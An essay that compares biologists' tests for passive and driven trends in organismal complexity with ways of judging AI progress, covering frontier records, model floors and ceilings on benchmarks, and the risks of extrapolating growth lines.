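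Lewis thinks that talk of general capability can be meaningful. People can often tell that one gap is larger than another without having a unit for either. The United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. It also seems safe to say that AI advanced further between GPT-2 and GPT-5 than between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Saying that it advanced twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024 requires a much finer comparison.

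Specific units also need care. Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day were constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Lines of code have a true zero and anyone with access can count them, so the acceleration in lines per engineer is real, but productivity has probably risen less.

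## What a rising frontier shows about the trend

Most charts of AI progress plot the best result so far, as an index score or a time horizon. A record like this can rise or stay level, but it can't fall. Similarly, the most complex organisms have become more complex over the history of life. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, knows of no serious author who explicitly denies this. Biologists disagree about whether this increase means that organisms in general tend to become more complex.

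### How a record can rise by chance

Suppose 16 lineages start at level 1, the lowest level of complexity at which an organism can survive. In each period, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Periods | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
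| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The record goes from 1 to 5 and the average more than doubles, although lineages above the lower limit are as likely to move down as up. If the same lineages started at level 20, far from the limit, then after four periods one would be at level 16, four at 18, six at 20, four at 22 and one at 24. The record would still rise, but the average would stay at 20.

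The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould applied this model to the whole history of life, including in a 1994 article for Scientific American. Gould called the lower limit the "left wall" and argued that life had to begin next to it, for reasons of chemistry and physics. Since then a few lineages have moved away from the wall. Many others have become simpler, but nobody notices them because simple organisms already occupied the territory they moved into. Bacteria are still the most common form of life. As Miconi points out, writers have sometimes read Gould as denying that the maximum has risen, when Gould rejected only the idea of a general push towards complexity.

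McShea calls a trend of this kind *passive*. In a *driven* trend, lineages across the whole range share a bias towards increase. The two terms describe the pattern of change, not its cause. Natural selection can act strongly on every lineage in a passive trend, as long as it favours complexity in some and simplicity in others. For example, large brains use so much energy that selection must have favoured them in primates, but that does not make the trend across all animals driven. If the zero-force evolutionary law is right, a driven trend can also arise without selection.

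Some theorists argue that selection favours complexity in general, either because complex organisms can cope with more kinds of disturbance or because predators and prey force each other to become more elaborate. Miconi finds both arguments one-sided. Beetles are simpler than chimpanzees, but there seem to be few situations that only the chimpanzee could survive. When researchers evolve computer programs in competition with one another, simple programs often beat complex ones by exploiting a single weakness. These examples are good evidence against the claim that complexity is always an advantage, but they don't show how often it is.

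### Three tests

One of the ways McShea proposed to tell the two kinds of trend apart is to look at the minimum complexity in a group. If the minimum rises while the group is growing more diverse, the trend is probably driven. If the group is shrinking, the minimum can rise just because the simplest members have died out.

A minimum that doesn't rise is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with either a passive trend or a weakly driven one. Suppose 1,000 independent lineages each have a 55% chance of moving up one level at each step and a 45% chance of moving down one, with no lower limit. After 500 steps the lineages are on average 50 levels higher, but the lowest is typically about 20 levels below where it started.

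A second test compares ancestors with their descendants. In a passive trend, increases and decreases should be about equally common, provided the ancestors were well above the limit. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that very simple ancestors can't be used for this test, because their descendants will probably be more complex in either kind of trend. In the example with 16 lineages, ten of those that started at level 1 end up higher and none end up lower. Of those that started at level 20, five end up higher and five lower.

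The third test uses the shape of the distribution within subgroups. Next to the limit, the 16 lineages pile up at the bottom, with a long tail above them. Far from the limit, they spread evenly in both directions. So if the whole group has a long upper tail but subgroups far from the limit do not, the trend is probably passive. If those subgroups have the same kind of tail, most lineages probably share a bias. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, turned this test into a way to divide a single trend into passive and driven portions. Wang applied it to fossil rodent size and to the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals.

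### What biologists found

McShea's 1996 review of animal complexity includes four cases with some evidence about the kind of trend:

| Group | Measure | Maximum | Minimum | Probable kind of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All animals | Cell types | Rose | Stable | Unclear, possibly passive |
| Free-living aquatic arthropods | Kinds of leg pairs | Rose, then levelled off | Rose for a time | Driven |
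| Vertebrates | Differences between bones of the spine | Rose | Roughly stable | Passive |
| Ammonoids (extinct shelled molluscs) | Folding of the seams in the shell | Rose, then levelled off | Rose slightly | Passive, according to the original researchers |

The evidence for a passive trend is most secure in vertebrates because it does not rely on the minimum alone. The bones of a fish's spine are nearly all alike, while a mammal's differ a great deal, so the maximum complexity has clearly risen. But when McShea compared ancestors with descendants, he found no bias towards increase.

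The ammonoids show that the three records do not always move together. The average and the maximum both rose for about the first half of the group's history. After that, the maximum levelled off and the average fell slightly. When a maximum stops rising while the group is still diversifying, McShea treats this as a sign of an upper limit.

The best case for a driven trend came later. *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea* (Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills, 2008) describes its result as a rare demonstration of a large-scale and "probably driven" trend across many independent lineages. Independence matters because each lineage is something like a separate run of the same experiment. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, Adamowicz cautions that the result applies to animals with bodies made of repeated units and "does not describe the history of all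 life". *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* accepts that the body regions of arthropods, the group that includes crustaceans, have become more specialised, but finds the origin, pace and manner of the change poorly understood.

These cases are not a fair sample of animals. McShea notes that researchers could usually see a trend in a group before they measured it, which may be why they chose that group. Most of the studies also measured one part of the body and assumed the rest had changed in the same way. His conclusion in 1996 was "emphatic agnosticism" about whether animals as a whole had become more complex.

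### Applying the tests to AI

A random walk is a poor explanation of AI progress, because developers make changes they expect to improve their models, and they keep the changes that work. Chance can still affect the record, since the best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few. If developers drew their models at random from an unchanging bell curve, the best of 10 would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Making more models would therefore raise the record somewhat even if developers got no better at making them.

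Biologists designed the three tests for organisms, so applying them to AI is an inference. They are useful here mainly for suggesting what to look for besides the record.

The minimum needs to be redefined to track whether models of a fixed size are improving. The weakest model in existence will never improve, because anyone can still train a tiny model that does almost nothing. The weakest model on sale will tend to improve, but partly because companies withdraw old ones, just as a biological minimum can rise through extinction. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that models of a fixed size are improving, since two of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models scored far higher than Llama models of roughly similar size released a few months earlier. The improvement therefore isn't confined to the largest models, although two pairs of models from different developers are thin evidence for a trend.

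Successive versions within one family are the closest thing in AI to ancestors and descendants, and published results mostly show improvement. METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. But these results are a badly biased sample, because a company is unlikely to release a new version that is worse than the old one. They resemble a fossil record that preserves only the descendants that improved. An evaluator would need results from all of a company's serious training runs, including the ones it abandoned, to find out how reliably a new round of training produces a better model.

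An overall improvement can also hide the loss of particular abilities. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra is stronger overall than Qwen 3.8 Max but worse at recognising colours and at grounding abstract concepts in images. Accuracy at counting stays low across the models tested, between 4.6% and 27.5%, even as overall accuracy rises. These comparisons are between different companies' models, so they do not show that any model lost an ability it once had.

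Yue and colleagues' experiments on reasoning training come closer to showing a loss, since the original models often overtook the trained ones when both had enough attempts. Training had apparently made some solutions common and others too rare to find. It is much less clear whether ordinary upgrades cause similar losses. Running old tests on new models would be the simplest check, but developers tend to stop reporting a test once scores approach the ceiling. Published results might therefore not show that a new model had become slightly worse at something its predecessors had mastered.

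The subgroup test is the hardest to transfer to AI. Companies choose how many small, medium and large models to offer, and those choices depend on what customers will pay for. A long upper tail in the scores of one company's models might therefore reflect its pricing rather than any tendency in how AI develops.

### A model's best performance and its reliable minimum

A record can also hide variation within a single model. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 simple prompts. In one, the model has to say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The models included the companies' most capable ones and their smaller, faster ones.

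The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. This lets the team measure a model's ceiling, which is how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts, and its floor, which is how often it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and all versions in a family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and their ceiling was 100%. Their floor averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. We should expect a drop of this kind, because a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly will answer all four in a family correctly only 89% of the time, even without repeated attempts.

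The floor is worth measuring because the ceiling, which gives credit for a single success, barely separates the weaker models from the best. In a comparison of 12 models, every ceiling was between 98.5% and 100%, but the lowest floor was 18.6%. Someone who wanted to use the worst of these models without supervision would find it much less reliable than the best.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, so reasoning training may do little to raise this part of the floor.

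Kelly and colleagues looked for prompts that cause failures, so their results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five chosen models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people, and took their early examples from social media. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but a random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores. The filtering might also lower the scores of those five models and their close relatives in particular, since the prompts include questions they are known to get wrong.

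The floor in this test is a property of one model, whereas the minimum in McShea's test belongs to the simplest member of a whole population. Every model's floor could rise while the weakest model on the market stayed just as weak at everything else. The exam is too new to show a trend, but repeating it on later models could show whether reliability is improving as fast as peak performance. About 80% of the prompts are still private, which should make it harder for developers to train on them.

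### Extending the line

Even a well-measured trend can mislead people who extend it too far. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured the complexity of organisms by the length of their functional DNA, leaving out repeated sequences. They plotted this length on a logarithmic scale against the dates when major groups first appeared. The points lay close to a straight line, whose slope implied that complexity had doubled about every 376 million years. They compared this growth with Moore's law, the exponential growth in the complexity of computers.

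"Life Before Earth" then extends the line back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, and dates it to 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the paper concludes that life began somewhere else. A simple bacterium has about 500,000 base pairs of functional DNA, which is 19 doublings from a single pair. At 376 million years each, those doublings take about 7.1 billion years, and bacteria were already on Earth about 3.5 billion years ago.

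Sharov and Gordon's line resembles a chart of the AI frontier because it joins groups that were more complex than anything before them. Growth was slower in groups that stayed simple. They calculate a doubling time of 756 million years for bacteria and 1,080 million for archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. They had reasons to expect exponential growth. For example, new genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome has more material from which new genes can form. But this explains growth in organisms that already have genes, and most of the extrapolated period comes before any known organism.

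Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2013) reanalysed the same data in *Life After Earth*. They point out that there is very little evidence from the Earth's first 2 billion years, and that the figure for early bacteria is a guess based on the smallest genomes alive today. The dates are uncertain too, by perhaps a billion years for the oldest. Random errors in the dates make the fitted line too flat, so it reaches one base pair at too early a date and makes life seem older than it is.

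Marzban and colleagues estimated that the true slope was about 1.14 times the fitted one. Their numbers imply that this correction alone moves the best estimate only from about 9.5 billion years ago to roughly 8.5 billion, still long before the Earth formed. It matters more that the 95% interval was wide enough to include 4.5 billion years once they allowed for errors in the dates and for the uncertainty of predicting so far beyond the data. The data are therefore consistent with life having begun on Earth, but they do not show that it did.

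Juckett (2026) returns to the idea in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, extending lines back in time for seven features of organisms, including genome length, cell size and the energy needed to build a cell. The lines reach very simple starting points between 7.2 and 10.5 billion years ago, with an average of 8.6 billion. The seven results are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They use many of the same organisms and dates, and some of the features are closely related, such as genome length and the number of genes. The line for the energy needed to build a cell has only four points.

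All seven also assume that complexity, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew at the same average rate before life began as it has since. The alternative is that chemistry on the early Earth gained complexity ten to twenty times as fast as later evolution did. Juckett, who calls the analysis speculative, prefers a constant rate because it is simpler. That is a weak reason when the process itself may have changed, since early chemistry had no genes to copy and no organisms for selection to act on. Sharov and Gordon think growth was probably slower before life began, while other scientists they cite think it was much faster.

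Extrapolation sometimes works. Juckett also plots the number of transistors in microprocessors, and the line, extended backward, reaches a single transistor in 1949, close to when Bell Labs demonstrated the first one. People could check this result because they already knew the answer, but forecasters extending a line into the future have no such check when they make the forecast.

Small changes in the growth rate also compound quickly. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's longest horizon of 27 hours would reach about 27,600 hours in three years, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. With the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, it would reach about 950 hours, or less than six months of full-time work.
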